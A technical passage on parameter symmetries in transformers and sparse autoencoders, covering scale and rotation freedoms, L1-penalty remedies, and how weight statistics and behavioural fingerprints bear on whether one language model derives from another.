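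| GELU unit | none | the activation |
| Gated unit | any nonzero factor on the value | the gate; activation times outgoing weights |
| Query and key | any invertible matrix, or far fewer with rotary positions | attention weights; W_Q W_Kᵀ |
| Value and output | any invertible matrix | W_V W_O |
| Residual stream | one rotation and one factor for the whole model | cosines between its vectors |

With rotary position embeddings, W_Q W_Kᵀ gives the attention scores only between a token and itself. For two tokens a fixed distance apart, the invariant is W_Q Θ W_Kᵀ, where Θ is the rotation for that distance. Rotating the residual stream changes the entries of both products, so comparing them across separately trained models requires aligning the streams first. Li and Shen align the streams, then match heads by their products instead of their raw weights. After further training the basis changes,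 they averaged pairs of language models with 160 million parameters with almost no increase in loss. Small loss barriers remained for models with billions of parameters.

These freedoms also affect training. Shirodkar (2026) notes in *Dead-Direction Conditioners* that Adam scales each weight separately, so its step depends on a head's arbitrary basis. Two rotated copies of one transformer can therefore learn different functions under Adam, as rescaled ReLU networks do under gradient descent. Shirodkar modified Adam to respect the symmetries, and a vision transformer trained from scratch with this version reached a validation loss of 1.71 instead of 2.12.

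### Sparse autoencoders

The activations of a language model often combine many concepts, so interpretability researchers train a second, simpler network to separate them. This network, a sparse autoencoder, takes an activation vector x and computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e),  x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

A sparse autoencoder has many more hidden units than its input x has coordinates. It is trained to produce a reconstruction x̂ close to x with only a few nonzero entries in its vector of hidden activations f. Researchers interpret each hidden unit as a feature. The unit's activation f_i gives the feature's strength, and the corresponding column d_i of the decoder matrix W_d gives the feature's direction in the model's activations.

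A sparse autoencoder is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so every feature has a free scale. The classic training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ f_i,

where the second term, an L1 penalty, pushes activations towards zero. Rescaling a unit by a preserves x̂, but the penalty changes from λf_i to λaf_i. With λ = 0.1, an activation of 10 and a decoder column of norm 1 cost a penalty of 1. An activation of 0.1 and a decoder column of norm 100 give the same reconstruction for a penalty of 0.01.

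This loss therefore has no useful minimum. Shrinking all the activations and enlarging the decoder always lowers it, and the penalty approaches zero without a single feature switching off. Two remedies are common:

- **Fix the norm.** Reset every decoder column to norm 1 after each training step. This is the unit-norm rule applied to outgoing weights instead of incoming ones.
- **Weight the penalty.** Replace λΣf_i by λΣf_i‖d_i‖. Rescaling multiplies f_i by a and divides ‖d_i‖ by a, so the penalty stays the same.

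The weighted penalty does not fix the scale of the activations, so two autoencoders trained with it can have activations of 5 and 50 for the same feature. Before comparing them, one should multiply each activation by the norm of its decoder column and divide the column by that norm. Ordinary weight decay on the decoder also stops its column norms from growing, but the final scale then depends on the strengths of the decay and the penalty.

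The L1 penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of every feature, whatever its scale, and neither remedy corrects this. If a single feature of true strength c is present and its decoder column has norm 1, the loss at activation f is (c − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = c − λ/2.

Some autoencoders have no penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each input. Rescaling their units by unequal factors can change which activations are kept, so it no longer preserves the function. In either design, the decoder columns lie in the coordinates of the model's own activations, so the cosine between features of two separately trained models is meaningless until those activations are aligned.

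### Does one model derive from another?

Weight comparisons are also used as evidence that one language model derives from another. Fine-tuning barely changes the scale or order of the units, and independent training runs would not produce nearly identical weights by chance. A very small raw difference between two models of the same architecture is therefore strong evidence of shared origin. A large difference is only weak evidence against it, because anyone can use the symmetries above to disguise a copy without retraining it.

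Summary statistics, such as the standard deviation of the weights in each layer, are easier to compare than full matrices, but they are poor evidence for or against two models being related. Suppose an attention head's value and output weights both have a standard deviation of 0.02. Multiplying the value weights by 5 and dividing the output weights by 5 changes these figures to 0.1 and 0.004 without affecting any prediction. Doing this with a different factor in each layer can hide a real match between two models or create a false one. Unrelated models can also have similar statistics because they use the same initialisation and a similar training recipe.

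The singular values of W_V W_O for each head are harder to disguise. Changes of basis inside the head don't affect them, and neither does a rotation of the residual stream once the normalisation gains are part of the weights. The common scale factor multiplies them all equally, so their ratios stay the same. Training can still change them, and any claimed match needs a comparison with models known to be unrelated.

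Other fingerprints use a network's behaviour. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, trained five networks on MNIST from different random seeds, each with five hidden layers of 512 units. For each pair, they found the rotation that best matched the last hidden activations of one network, the donor, to those of the other. They then ran the donor's output layer on the other network's activations and used its average outputs for each digit as the donor's fingerprint.

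Fingerprints from one set of images correctly identified the donor on a separate set in all 20 pairings. The p-value of 0.0083 is 1/120, the lowest possible with five networks, because they have 120 orderings. The result shows that independently trained networks stay distinguishable after alignment, but the experiment didn't test lineage, because none of the networks was a fine-tuned or disguised copy of another.

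The method would probably also fail under deliberate rescaling. A rotation can't undo unequal rescaling of the donor's units, so such rescaling would change the best rotation and therefore the fingerprint. Dividing each unit's activations by their norm before fitting the rotation, and adjusting the output layer to match, would fix this.

A fingerprint taken only from a model's final outputs stays the same under any change of weights that preserves the function. But a model trained to imitate another's answers can produce similar outputs without sharing any weights, so matching outputs alone don't show that anyone copied the weights.
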